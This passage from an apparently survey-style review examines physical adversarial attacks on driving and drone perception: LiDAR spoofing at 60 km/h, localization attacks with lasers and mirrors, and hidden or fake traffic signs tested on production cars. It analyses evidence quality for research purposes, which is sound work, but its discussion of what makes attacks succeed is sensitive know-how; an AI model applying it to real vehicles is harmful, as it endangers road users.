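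KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents a camera-only model that scored higher than NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim. The model is small by current standards, with 68 million parameters, and trains in less than a day on one machine with eight processors. The scores measure ordinary driving, without attacks. But KE:SAI released the model, its data and its training method, so researchers can attack a competitive driving model, then repeat its training with a defence added. NVIDIA released Alpamayo 1's weights, so white-box attacks are possible on it too, but outsiders can't repeat its training because NVIDIA kept the data and method private.

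## Research cars, small-scale cars and mixed setups

A simulator calculates how hard the car brakes and what its sensors measure, and an error in either calculation can change a test's result. Physical platforms replace some of these calculations with real parts. A full-size research car with an open driving stack replaces nearly all of them, but Shen and colleagues estimate that it costs about $250,000, and few laboratories want to risk crashing one. Most physical tests therefore use a smaller or slower vehicle, or simulate part of the setup.

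### What each platform keeps

Shen and colleagues have two vehicles for physical tests with PASS. One is a Lincoln MKZ saloon with a 32-beam LiDAR, five cameras, two radars and a computer with a graphics processor. Software can control the car electronically, and an emergency switch stops it. The other is a bare chassis with the wheelbase and track width of an ordinary car and sensors similar to the Lincoln's. Without a body, it may brake differently from a complete car.

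Small-scale cars are cheap enough that researchers can risk crashing them in tests. F1TENTH is a one-tenth-scale racing car, usually with a LiDAR that scans a single horizontal plane. DonkeyCar is a kit for turning a hobby car into one that steers by camera. Researchers can't use a single-plane LiDAR to test attacks on 3D object detectors, and the small onboard computers run smaller networks than a research car does. A failure may therefore come from the small network and be weak evidence of how a full driving stack would behave.

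Scale also distorts the timing. A car's braking distance is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration, and tyre grip, which limits the deceleration, doesn't shrink with the car. At 30 mph (13.4 m/s) and 6 m/s², a full-size car stops in 15 metres, so a one-tenth-scale model should stop in 1.5 metres. If the model drives at a tenth of the speed, it stops in just 15 centimetres. To get the right distance, it has to drive faster:

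$$v_{\text{model}} = \frac{v}{\sqrt{10}} = \frac{13.4}{3.16} \approx 4.2 \text{ m/s}$$

But at that speed the model covers the last metre before a sign in 0.24 seconds, while the full-size car takes 0.75 seconds to cover the corresponding 10 metres. A camera running at 30 frames a second records about 7 frames on the model and 22 on the full-size car. The model can reproduce either the braking distance or the number of frames, but not both with the same camera. The success of a sign attack depends on both. The problem would remain even if the small car failed in exactly the same places as its simulated copy.

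In a static bench test, researchers fix a real sensor in place, without a vehicle, and measure how an attack changes its readings. This is useful for comparing sensors but leaves out vibration, changing distance and the difficulty of hitting a moving target.

| Platform | Speed | Braking distance | Sensor height | Computing hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size research car | Up to road speed, but often low in attack tests | Real | Real | Full driving stack |
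| Car-sized chassis | Usually low | Real brakes, but no car body | Close to a car's | Full driving stack |
| Small-scale car | A few metres per second | Wrong for its scale unless the speed is adjusted | Usually under 30 cm | Small computer, simpler models |
| Static bench | None | None | Chosen by the researcher | Often one component on a desktop computer |

### Real vehicles in simulated traffic

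Engineers name mixed setups after the real parts they contain. In a software-in-the-loop test, the driving stack is real and everything else is simulated, as in most CARLA studies. A hardware-in-the-loop test adds the vehicle's own computer or sensors and can show whether the software keeps up in real time. In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, a real vehicle moves while a simulator supplies some of what it reacts to. In a mixed-reality test, real and simulated objects share a scene.

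For attack studies, the most important detail is where the simulated objects enter the driving stack. An attack on perception can work if the simulator supplies camera images, because the perception module has to interpret them, but a list of object positions bypasses that module.

*VP-AutoTest* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test site in China where real cars drive among virtual ones. The platform sends each real car the positions of the virtual vehicles, so a virtual car can cut in dangerously without risk of damage. A camouflage pattern on that virtual car would have no effect, because it doesn't appear in the real car's camera images. The platform therefore suits tests of how a car plans its driving around hostile drivers. It also has a driverless vehicle with a foam body for dangerous manoeuvres with a physical opponent.

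In one experiment, an algorithm made the surrounding vehicles more aggressive when the test car coped well. The share of hazardous events, in which the cars were less than 2.5 seconds from a collision, rose from 2.64% to 5.80%. In one case, a virtual or physical opponent at an intersection sped up from 9 to 12 km/h and the test car failed to give way. These hazards were generated, like the hostile traffic in SSAD, and the speeds were far below those of most serious crashes.

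Cui and colleagues also compared mixed tests with fully physical ones in five ordinary situations, such as lane changes and roundabouts, none of which involved hostile traffic. The correlation between the vehicles' movements was at least 0.985 in each, although the mixed tests showed larger oscillations, mainly because of delays and simplified models of the other vehicles. The high correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the team first stretched and compressed the recordings in time to line them up, which can hide the delays that a mixed setup introduces. The platform's roadside units can take up to 200 milliseconds to deliver data, and a car at 60 km/h travels 3.3 metres in that time.

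In one test with three real and three virtual cars, the real cars revealed a problem that had not appeared in simulation. A real car braked more gently than it had in the simulation, which caused another car to make an emergency stop in the middle of the intersection. All six cars got through safely.

In tests with real cars, safety drivers often take over before anyone can see whether the software would have recovered. VP-AutoTest can continue such a run in simulation from the moment of the takeover. In the published example, the software completed its left turn because the simulated oncoming car slowed down, which a real driver might not have done.

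*MetAdv* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a mixed platform built specifically for attacks. The top layer provides a common interface for choosing attacks and running tests, the middle one runs the CARLA simulator, and the bottom one passes control commands from the simulation to physical vehicles. The platform includes 23 digital and 10 physical attacks, and a language model can choose another road user to turn into a threat. Users can test perception models, end-to-end models and systems based on language models.

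MetAdv's supported vehicles range from two small laboratory robots, LIMO and JetBot, to production cars made by Tesla, Xiaomi and Xpeng. It can also record the brain activity and eye movements of a person in the driving seat. The paper is a three-page demonstration and gives no data on attack success rates, collisions or takeovers. It shows that the team connected many attacks and vehicles, but not that an attack found in CARLA has the same effect on any of the cars. If a physical car only carries out commands calculated from simulated images, the test checks how the car moves but not whether it resists a printed patch.

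Liu and colleagues suggest measuring robustness by comparing how often human drivers take over, but that rate would partly depend on how cautious the drivers are. Cui and colleagues cite statistics in which 77% of takeovers happened because the driver chose to intervene, without a system failure, so a takeover is poor evidence that an attack would have caused a crash.

*A Mixed-Reality Testbed for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a testbed that connects CARLA to physical robots and synchronises real and virtual vehicles. Its developers plan to open it to other researchers over the internet, which could make mixed tests much cheaper. The published experiments cover perception, planning and control but do not include attacks.

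### LiDAR spoofing at 60 km/h

LiDAR spoofing attacks use laser light to insert false points into a sensor's scan or remove real ones. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) lists no earlier physical test on a target moving faster than 5 km/h, at a distance beyond 15 metres, or on a vehicle controlled by a driving stack.

Sato and colleagues tested much higher speeds on a straight, flat private road. A person drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof towards a pedestrian standing 2 metres outside the lane, and the attack equipment stood at the roadside. The team made four passes at each of six speeds from 10 to 60 km/h. The attack started when the car was up to 110 metres from the equipment, but the success rates cover only the last 70 metres before the pedestrian, after the car had reached its test speed.

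The attack had a success rate of at least 96% until the car was 20 metres from the pedestrian. This main result is for the Livox Horizon, a LiDAR that varies the timing of its pulses but lacks pulse fingerprinting, a check meant to reject pulses from other devices. A separate test used a redesigned attack and a different object detector with the Hesai AT128, which has this check. The table shows the percentage of scans in which the detector missed the pedestrian. The attack columns give the reported success rates at 60 km/h, and the other columns are calculated from the detection rates without an attack.

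| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, no attack | Horizon, attack | AT128, no attack | AT128, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 50–60 m | 6 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 40–50 m | 11 | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| 30–40 m | 0 | 100 | 47 | 87 |
| 20–30 m | 0 | 96 | 51 | 50 |
| 10–20 m | 0 | 85 | 50 | 72 |
| 0–10 m | 50 | 85 | 68 | 27 |

The Horizon result is strong because the detector missed almost nothing between 10 and 40 metres without an attack. But the sample is small. A car at 60 km/h covers 10 metres in 0.6 seconds, so if the LiDAR makes ten scans a second, four passes give about 24 scans for each row. A single detection among them would lower the attack's success rate to 96%. The scans also come from one road and one type of scene.

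Sato and colleagues stress the 20-metre limit because that is the braking distance at 60 km/h, not counting the car's reaction time. A half-second delay would add 8 metres, so the car would need to detect the pedestrian from about 28 metres away. The Horizon's detector missed the pedestrian in every scan between 30 and 70 metres, so the attack looks at least as dangerous as the 20-metre figure suggests.

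With the AT128, the 50% success rate at 20 to 30 metres is no evidence that the attack had an effect, since the detector missed the pedestrian just as often without it. In the nearest range, the detector did better under attack. But from 50 to 70 metres, the detector was perfect without the attack and useless with it, and a car at this speed needs those early detections to brake. The low success rate close to the pedestrian therefore doesn't mean that fingerprinting made the attack harmless.

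The team also inserted a false wall into the readings of an older LiDAR, the Velodyne VLP-32c, while the car was moving at 60 km/h. On average, the attack added about 1,000 points when the car was 20 to 30 metres from the wall, but only 248 at 50 to 60 metres. A person was driving, so the test measured the false readings but not any braking they might cause.

### What happened when software was driving

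In a separate test, Autoware.ai, an older version of the Autoware stack, drove a small research vehicle called PIXKIT. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres before an inflatable mock car the size of an SUV. When the attack removed the mock car from the LiDAR readings, the vehicle drove into it. In another run, a false wall made the vehicle stop for as long as the attack lasted.

The vehicle drove at up to 5 km/h in the removal test and 15 km/h in the false-wall test. Sato and colleagues chose the lower speed to avoid damage and the higher one because it was the fastest their test road allowed. They describe the outcomes but don't report the number of runs, so the results show that a crash is possible but not how often one would happen.

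A slow test is harder for the attacker in some ways. At 5 km/h, the vehicle needs about five seconds to cover the 7 metres between its normal stopping point and the mock car. The attack had to keep the mock car hidden for that whole time, because the vehicle could brake to a halt within centimetres at any point. At 60 km/h, a car covers the distance from 70 to 28 metres in 2.5 seconds, but the attacker's equipment has to follow a much faster target from further away.

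The bigger limitation is that no published run combined a newer LiDAR, a speed of 60 km/h and software in control of the vehicle. The vehicle in the crash test used the old VLP-32c LiDAR and a simple detector that grouped nearby LiDAR points into objects. Sato and colleagues consider serious consequences at high speed very likely. This is a reasonable inference from the two experiments, but they haven't demonstrated such consequences.

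A camera or radar might also have detected the mock car. In their survey of sensor attacks, Zhang and colleagues explain how the removal attack could lead to a collision, but only by assuming that LiDAR dominates sensor fusion. They add that the object must stay undetected almost continuously. Sato and colleagues argue that highly automated cars rely heavily on LiDAR and that fusion is far from a sufficient defence. Their test can't settle this because it didn't include fusion.

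### What newer LiDARs changed

Timing randomisation makes it hard for an attacker to predict when the LiDAR will measure each point, which blocks attacks that need to place false points precisely. In the sensor comparison in *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024), none of the three models from 2016 and 2017 has this feature, but five of the six from 2019 to 2021 do. The false-wall tests above used one of the models without it, so they provide little evidence about cars with newer LiDARs.

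Removal attacks don't need such precise timing, which is why one worked on the Horizon, but pulse fingerprinting is more of an obstacle to them. On a static bench, the older removal attack erased at most about 20% of the points from two LiDARs with fingerprinting, while the redesigned attack erased 96% on one and 100% on the other. In an outdoor test with a stationary LiDAR, the redesigned attack hid a real, stationary car 12 metres away in 98% of scans over 15 seconds.

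The quality of the safeguard also varies. The Livox Mid-360, a third LiDAR with fingerprinting, failed to stop even the older attack. Manufacturers added both features to prevent interference between LiDARs, not to stop attackers, so finding a feature on a data sheet can't replace testing the particular model. Sato and colleagues still recommend newer LiDARs. They informed companies working on Level 3 and Level 4 cars before publishing.

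### Making a vehicle lose its position

A vehicle can also use LiDAR to work out where it is. In scan matching, software compares each new scan with earlier scans or a stored map and finds the movement that lines them up best. False or missing points can bias this calculation, and the errors can build up. If every scan added a sideways error of one centimetre, at ten scans a second the position estimate would be off by 29 centimetres after 2.9 seconds. A car centred in its lane would touch the lane line after drifting about 29 centimetres on a local road or 74 centimetres on a highway.

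A group at Keio University in Japan has published three physical tests of such attacks, and in each, the attacker knew the route. *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) used laser spoofing against a ground vehicle outdoors. (SLAM stands for simultaneous localization and mapping, in which a machine builds a map while finding its place in it.) *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) tested a false wall that keeps moving, indoors, where many surfaces help the software find its position. *MirrorDrift* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) replaced the laser with a full-length mirror beside the path of an electric wheelchair.

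| Attack | Platform and LiDAR | Reported error in position |
|---|---|---|
| Laser, points removed | Ground vehicle, VLP-32c | 8.4 m, 6.1 m and 4.2 m for three algorithms |
| Laser, false wall | Ground vehicle, VLP-32c | 4.8 m, 4.1 m and 2.8 m for the same algorithms |
| Laser, moving false wall | Sensor rig indoors, VLP-16 | At least 3 m in nearly all reruns, for three algorithms |
| Moving mirror | Electric wheelchair, AT128 | 6.0 m, 3.5 m and 4.8 m for three algorithms |

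All of these errors are much larger than the margin a car has within its lane. *SLAMSpoof* highlights errors above 4.2 metres for every algorithm, but this holds only for attacks that removed points. The test conditions also favoured the attacker. The team limited the LiDAR's range to 50 metres, although Guesmi and Shafique list 200 metres for this model. Distant buildings might have helped the software correct the error. The software also had no other sensor to rely on.

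In the *SLAMSpoof* simulation, the false wall caused larger errors than removal for two of the three algorithms at the most vulnerable places on the route. In the physical test, removal caused larger errors for all three. Nagata and colleagues think the results differed because their equipment could fill only 8 to 10 of the LiDAR's 32 rows with false points, while the simulation assumed a more complete wall.

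The moving wall's success rate of nearly 100% comes from running each algorithm 100 times on the same recorded data with different random settings, not from 100 physical attacks. These reruns show that the result doesn't depend on a particular random setting. In simulations on an outdoor dataset, the moving wall succeeded in 87.2% of trials, compared with 22.8% for a stationary one. Nagata and colleagues expect the attack to be less effective against LiDARs with timing randomisation or fingerprinting. Their proposed defence, which switches to inertial sensors when the two position estimates disagree, detected 97% of the errors in simulation, but they didn't test it physically.

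The mirror test matters most for newer LiDARs that reject foreign pulses, because a mirror reflects the LiDAR's own pulses. In the simulation, the reflected points caused most of the error, while blocking the view alone added little or none. Two of the three algorithms also used an inertial sensor, but their position estimates were still off by 3.5 and 4.8 metres.

The errors were larger than in simulation, where average errors ranged from 2.3 to 3.3 metres, but the simulation used a different LiDAR with a wider field of view. The mirror also has to be close to the route, since most of the benefit of careful placement disappeared beyond 3 metres in simulation. In the outdoor test, wind forced the team to move the mirror by hand.

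The wheelchair and indoor tests used recorded sensor data, and *SLAMSpoof* also reports errors in estimated paths. These results don't show where a vehicle would have gone if it had steered by the false position. *DisorientLiDAR* (2025) says its localization attack was tested on "real-world autonomous driving systems", but its examples are KITTI and point clouds collected by a real vehicle. A car that began to drift could still detect lane markings with its camera, or check its position against satellite navigation and wheel sensors. Testing this would require the vehicle to drive itself while under attack.

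## Tests on cars sold to the public

A car from a dealer has the manufacturer's own cameras, trained models and brakes, so test results don't depend on how well a substitute matches the real product. But researchers can see very little of what happens inside the car. They have no access to the model, so they usually have to rely on transfer attacks. They often don't know which software version the car runs, and an update can change it between two test days. When an attack on a road sign fails, they can't tell whether the detector read the sign correctly, the tracker bridged a short gap in detections or the car relied on its map.

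Researchers can still watch the dashboard display, read messages on the car's internal data network, or measure how the car moves. The display is the easiest to use, but it shows only the information presented to the driver. The car may not slow down for a speed limit it displays, and the software may recognize a sign without displaying it. Lane-keeping systems raise a similar problem, and *Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026) examines cases in which production systems give no warning. A test scored from the display covers the whole sign-recognition function, including any tracking and memory, but not how the car responds.

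Many studies of sign attacks avoid these difficulties by not testing production systems. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025), for example, attacks classifiers trained on the GTSRB and LISA sign datasets instead.

### Early tests on single cars

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at the car-electronics company Harman altered speed-limit signs so that a car would read a different speed. They believed this was the first successful attack of its kind on a commercial system.

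The car's sign recognition worked only while the car was moving, so they couldn't try out signs on it in a laboratory. Instead they showed about 1,500 altered signs on a television, photographed them from various angles and distances, and ran a classifier that they hadn't used to design the signs. They scored each sign as follows:

$$\text{PASR} = \frac{\text{views with the clean sign read correctly and the altered sign misread}}{\text{views with the clean sign read correctly}}$$

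PASR (physical adversarial success rate) excludes any view in which the classifier misreads the clean sign, so the classifier's ordinary mistakes don't count as successful attacks. About 100 signs scored above 0.9. The team chose some of these by hand, printed them at full size and drove past them on a test track in the Negev desert at 30 to 70 km/h.

About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and these worked on almost every lap. The team had already discarded more than 90% of its candidates, so the 40% rate doesn't apply to adversarial signs in general. But an attacker could screen signs in the same way and would need only one that worked.

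The figure also depends on how Morgulis and colleagues scored the car's reactions. They counted a wrong speed as a successful attack and no reaction as a failed one, since ignoring a suspicious sign is a reasonable defence. In a study of attacks that hide signs, no reaction would count as a success. Some signs made the recognition system freeze for about a minute. The team counted these freezes as successes too, but couldn't explain them without access to the software.

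Researchers can get such access through reverse engineering, although it takes a lot of work. Morgulis and colleagues describe how Tencent's Keen Security Lab did this with a Tesla. The lab set off the automatic wipers by showing noise on a screen in front of the car. It also found that the car might miss a heavily blurred lane marking. Stickers on the road might also create a false lane, though the lab hadn't demonstrated this in real driving conditions.

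Researchers tested further sign attacks on single production cars in 2022 and 2024. Tests like these can show that a particular car is vulnerable, but not how common the weakness is.

### Thirty combinations on four car models

Ningfei Wang and colleagues ran a much broader test, described in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), and presented it at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They did the work at UC Irvine, which calls it the first large-scale evaluation of sign recognition in top-selling consumer brands (UC Irvine, 2025).

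The team tested four car models with stop signs and speed-limit signs. They used three published attacks, designed each on two surrogate models, and made three runs with each setup. They drove all the runs at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. The attacks were all meant to hide the sign, so a run succeeded if the car failed to display it.

Two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) succeeded, while the average success rate in the original papers was 51.6%. These figures measure different things, because the first is a share of combinations on closed products and the second averages results from tests with different models and scoring rules. But the gap is large enough to show that the published rates were a poor guide to results on these cars.

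Both successes were against the same car's stop-sign function, and both worked in all three runs. Three attacks and two surrogates give six combinations for each sign function, so 30 combinations correspond to five functions across the four cars. On that count, two of six combinations worked on the vulnerable function and none of 24 worked on the rest. An attacker who knew which car was vulnerable could therefore expect a success rate well above the 6.67% average, while these particular attacks posed little risk to owners of the other cars.

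The failures are weaker evidence than the successes. Some of the original teams hadn't released their code, so the Irvine team rebuilt those attacks from the published descriptions, and an imperfect copy might fail on any car. A combination that failed in all three runs might still work occasionally. The tests also took place at a single site, which limits the range of backgrounds and light.

The paper doesn't identify which result belongs to which car. This protects owners, but it also prevents other researchers from retesting the vulnerable model or checking whether an update has fixed it.

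### Why a remembered sign is hard to hide

The Irvine team proposes that many of the attacks failed because of spatial memorization. When a car with this feature recognises a sign, it stores the sign's location and keeps the result even if the sign later leaves the camera's view. To test for this, the team showed each car a sign briefly and then hid it. Three of the four cars still had the sign stored 60 seconds later.

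This is far longer than a tracker's usual two seconds. It is also sensible, since a speed limit still applies after the car passes the sign, and a lorry may block the view of a stop sign as the car approaches.

Memory makes hiding a sign much harder than creating a false one. Suppose a car has n separate opportunities to recognise a sign as it approaches, and the attack works at opportunity i with probability pᵢ. If the opportunities are independent, the chances of success for a whole approach are:

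$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i \qquad\qquad P_{\text{false}} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

An attack that hides a real sign must work every time the car could recognise it, because the car stores a sign in memory after recognising it once. For the same reason, a false sign has to be recognised only once. If a car has ten independent opportunities to recognise a sign, and either attack has a 90% chance of working at each, hiding succeeds in 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of approaches, and a false sign fails in 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

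| Success rate at each of ten opportunities | Real sign stays hidden | False sign appears |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost never | 65% |
| 30% | Almost never | 97% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | Almost always |
| 99% | 90% | Almost always |

An attack that hides a real sign and one that creates a false sign could both succeed in 90% of frames but have very different results on a car with memory. A study that reports only the average success rate per frame would not show this difference.

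Memory also changes the effect of speed. The ShapeShifter pattern made the simulated car in PASS run the sign only at 10 mph, but a car that remembered the sign for a minute would probably have stopped even then. Driving slowly gives such a car more chances to recognise the sign. A car takes 13.4 seconds to cover the last 30 metres at 5 mph, compared with 2.2 seconds at 30 mph. If it had ten chances at 30 mph, it would have about 60 at 5 mph, and an attack that worked 90% of the time on each would hide the sign in 35% of approaches at 30 mph but only 0.2% at 5 mph. The tests on the car park roof may therefore have made hiding attacks look less dangerous than they would be on a road.

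These calculations depend on what counts as an opportunity. If a car stores a sign after detecting it in a single frame, every frame is an opportunity. But a car may require several detections in a row. Suppose an attack has a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each of 100 independent frames. If the car needs four detections in a row, it has only about a 0.9% chance of getting them, so the attack would hide the sign in about 99% of approaches despite the car's memory. If the car needs only one detection, the attack would almost never succeed. Researchers can't easily find out which rule a car uses without access to its software.

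Clustered misses would also reduce the advantage of a false sign. In the extreme case, where an attack works throughout 90% of approaches and never in the rest, hiding attacks and false signs both succeed 90% of the time.

Poor transfer could also explain the 28 failures. If the attacks transferred so badly that the cars read the signs easily in nearly every frame, they would have failed on a car without memory too. The display can't show whether memory or poor transfer was responsible, because it looks the same whether the detector recognised the sign once or a hundred times. The 2023 simulation study by an overlapping team found that hiding attacks can fail even without long-term memory. The memory test shows that most of these cars have a feature that makes hiding harder, but not how many of the failures that feature caused.

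### False signs on two production cars

The study tested the four cars only with attacks that hide real signs, so it doesn't show how often a fake sign would fool them. UC Irvine's announcement of the study nevertheless suggests that the attacks made some vehicles detect signs that weren't there. In the announcement, Ningfei Wang says that memory makes faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected".

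Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, tested false signs on production cars. Their method, DiffSign, uses an image generator to make pictures that resemble adverts or graffiti but that sign detectors classify as a chosen sign. They tested two cars from leading brands on a sunny afternoon, with the picture either in front of the car or off to the side. Their main target was a 5 km/h speed limit sign, because one of the cars couldn't recognise stop signs. They also tried to make one car detect a children-crossing sign.

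A researcher in the back seat watched the displays during ten passes in each situation. The false sign appeared in 97% of passes overall. After each pass, the team moved the car away from the site and made sure its memory was clear, because a false sign left over from one pass could have counted as a success in the next. Tests that try to hide a sign need the same precaution, because a clean sign still in memory from a control run would make the attack look like a failure.

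The gap between 97% and 6.67% fits the prediction that false signs are easier, but the two studies also used different cars and attack methods, and the method may explain much of the difference. Ma and colleagues pasted patterns from DiffSign and an older false-sign attack, SIB, into photographs and tested them on eight open-source detectors. SIB succeeded 98.6% of the time on the detector its designers had used, but mostly less than 5% on the others. DiffSign averaged 82.7% across all eight. A method that transfers this much better would probably do better on a closed product even if hiding and false signs were equally difficult. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to use the same method for both kinds of attack on the same cars.

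The 97% figure is also a poor measure of how reliably DiffSign fools the cars' detectors, because a 30% success rate at each of ten independent opportunities would produce it.

The car tests also had no control, such as a harmless picture with similar shapes and colours. On open-source detectors, images made without the part of the method that targets the detector succeeded less than 1% of the time. This suggests that ordinary generated artwork rarely passes for a sign, but the cars' own systems might be easier to confuse. People weren't completely fooled either. In a survey of 121 participants, 21% thought the DiffSign images contained a real sign, and only 41% thought such an image was likely to appear in daily life.

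The tests on the cars measured only what appeared on the display. To study the effect on driving, Ma and colleagues ran simulations in PASS, where a false stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs. The older attacks never made it stop, apparently because the car detected them only at short range, too late to affect its decisions. The simulations show how a recognised stop sign could affect one open driving stack, but not whether either production car would have braked for a false 5 km/h limit.

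### A production camera with substitute software

Some studies use a commercial car's camera but not its software. Prompted by 16 crashes in which Teslas with Autopilot engaged hit parked emergency vehicles, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) investigated in *PaniCar* whether flashing emergency lights could make driver-assistance systems miss a vehicle. They ran four open-source detectors on video they had collected from the cameras of seven commercial systems, including a 2023 Tesla Model 3.

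In one 30-second recording from the Tesla's front camera, a parked car had its emergency lights off for the first half and on for the second. The detectors' confidence that it was a car stayed above 0.9 while the lights were off, but fluctuated once they were on, at times falling below 0.4 for three of the detectors. The effect was mainly a problem in the dark, and adding a tracker didn't remove it.

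This shows that a production camera can record enough glare to confuse common detectors, but not that Tesla's software has the same problem. Feldman and colleagues state that their findings may not match the real causes of the crashes. Investigators had already identified driver distraction as a primary cause. The US road-safety regulator NHTSA told the team that it knew of some systems that "have not responded appropriately when emergency flashing lights were present". This supports the general concern but doesn't confirm that the detectors were at fault. Tesla replied that its programme of rewards for reporting security flaws did not cover adversarial changes to the environment.

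### Production cars also fail without an attack

Researchers who measure a car's behaviour also need to know how often it fails when nobody is attacking it. *Will it stop?* (Cellina, Donà and colleagues, 2026) provides this baseline for emergency braking. The team, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, drove two recent production cars towards a stationary dummy car on a Dutch test track in March 2026. They measured the cars' movements with a precise satellite receiver and motion sensors, so they didn't need access to the manufacturers' software.

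In 20 emergency-braking runs at speeds up to 70 km/h, the car stopped by itself 16 times. In the other four, automatic braking hadn't started by the last point at which the driver could safely swerve, so the driver took over. All the standard runs below 40 km/h succeeded. Adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead, stopped the car in nearly all its standard runs, though its success rate fell somewhat from 80 km/h upward.

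An attack study could easily mistake such ordinary failures for successes. If a car fails to brake in one of five runs without an attack, the chance of at least one failure in three runs is:

$$1 - 0.8^3 = 0.488$$

Nearly half of all three-run tests would therefore include at least one failure even if the attack had no effect. The failure rate without an attack depends on the car and its speed, so researchers need control runs with the same car at the same speed.

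The driver can also affect the result. Cellina and colleagues compared 12 emergency-braking runs and found that the car's speed during the approach varied about six times as much in failed runs as in successful ones. The sample was small, and they don't claim that the variation caused the failures. They also told drivers to steer as little as possible, because a car may treat steering as a sign that the driver is alert and hold back its emergency braking. A driver who knows that an attack is under way might hesitate or touch the wheel, and the car might then fail to brake for a reason unrelated to the attack.

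## Aerial datasets and flight simulators

A failed test flight can destroy the drone, so researchers study many attacks with recorded aerial images or in flight simulators. The choice depends on the task under attack. Researchers can use images to test whether a detector misses a car, but they need a simulator to test whether a false gyroscope reading would tip the drone over.

| Task | What the attack tries to cause | Usual data or simulator | Loop |
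|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting objects from the air | A missed or mislabelled object | VisDrone, UAVDT | Open |
| Following a target | Loss of the target, or a switch to a decoy | UAV123, UAVDT, rendered streets | Usually open |
| Avoiding obstacles | A collision | AirSim and its successors | Closed |
| Choosing a landing site | A landing in a dangerous place | Rendered rooftops, AirSim | Open or closed |
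| Holding position and attitude (tilt and heading) | Drift off course or a crash | gym-pybullet-drones, Gazebo with PX4 or ArduPilot | Closed |

### VisDrone, UAVDT and UAV123

These three public datasets consist mainly of images and video from drones.

| Dataset | Source | Size | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisDrone | Drones over 14 Chinese cities | 10,209 images and 288 videos | 10 classes of people and vehicles |
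| UAVDT | Drones over city roads, squares and junctions | 100 videos, about 80,000 frames | Cars, trucks and buses |
| UAV123 | Low-flying drones, plus 8 simulated videos | 123 videos, over 110,000 frames | One target in each video |

UAVDT records the weather, altitude and camera angle, so a researcher can check whether an adversarial patch that works at 20 metres still works at 80.

In UAV123, the tracker receives the target's box in the first frame and must then follow the target through the video. An attack that pulls the box onto a neighbouring object can therefore cause an error that lasts for the rest of the video. One common score is the share of frames in which the predicted centre lies within 20 pixels of the true one. This threshold is too lenient for small targets. If two cars parked side by side are each 15 pixels wide, the box can move from one to the other and still count as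 correct.

None of the three datasets was built around attacks, so researchers have to add them afterwards, as they do with KITTI and nuScenes.

### Why road images are a poor guide

Objects look much smaller from the air than from the road. Suppose a drone's camera has an 80° field of view and takes images 1,920 pixels wide. From 100 metres up, looking straight down, each metre on the ground takes up about 11 pixels. A car is about 51 pixels long, and a 10-inch patch, the smallest size in the REAP benchmark, is 3 pixels wide. Many detectors first shrink the image to about 640 pixels across, which leaves 17 pixels for the car and one for the patch. This erases the patch's pattern, even if the same pattern worked well on a road sign 10 metres away.

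An aerial camera also captures different surfaces from a car's camera. When it points 60° below the horizontal, the side of a car appears at half its height, and at 80° it appears at 17%. At that angle, a patch on a door or a road sign is barely visible, while the roof, which a car's camera hardly captures, fills most of the car's outline.

Motion blur comes mostly from the drone's rotation. If the drone turns at 30° a second and the exposure lasts a hundredth of a second, the image smears across 6 pixels, twice the width of the 10-inch patch. Flying forward at the same height at 10 metres a second smears the image by only about one pixel.

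These effects can also help the attacker, because they weaken the detector. Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)*, expect blur and perspective to make physical attacks more effective. They also cite printed patches that were designed to allow for changes in altitude, angle and light, and that had success rates above 80%. In Armory's rendered scenes, a patch did more damage in overhead views than at street level. But in the ALLUDE tests, attacks succeeded far less often when the camera flew over the object. Results from road images could therefore overstate or understate the danger to a drone.

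### No standard benchmark for physical attacks

The survey, published in January 2026, found no standard benchmark of physical attacks on small drones. Researchers instead use clean datasets such as VisDrone or COCO and choose their own patch sizes, altitudes and angles. If one group reports 80% success and another 40%, the difference may come entirely from those choices. COCO is an especially weak substitute because most of its photographs were taken from ground level.

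Sharifi and colleagues also found that few defences for drone cameras had run on actual drone hardware, where vibration blurs the images and the small computer has little power to spare. Most studies measured detection errors but not their effect on the flight path. The studies in Nassi and colleagues' older survey seemed to examine effects on flight more often, but they mostly covered attacks through software or radio links.

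### Images, flight dynamics and flight code

A drone simulator has to reproduce the camera images, the physics of flight and the software that flies the aircraft, and few do all three well.

AirSim, which Microsoft released in 2017, renders detailed scenes with Unreal Engine 4 and simulates multirotor flight accurately enough for much navigation research. It suits tests whose results depend on camera images, but its streets lack realistic traffic and pedestrians.

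Gazebo usually has plainer images, but it connects to PX4 and to ArduPilot, another popular open-source autopilot, so the simulated drone can run the same flight code as a real one. This matters for sensor attacks because PX4 predicts the drone's position from its motion and ignores a satellite reading that differs too much from the prediction. A simulator that feeds false positions directly to the controller skips this check and can make an attack look easier than it is.

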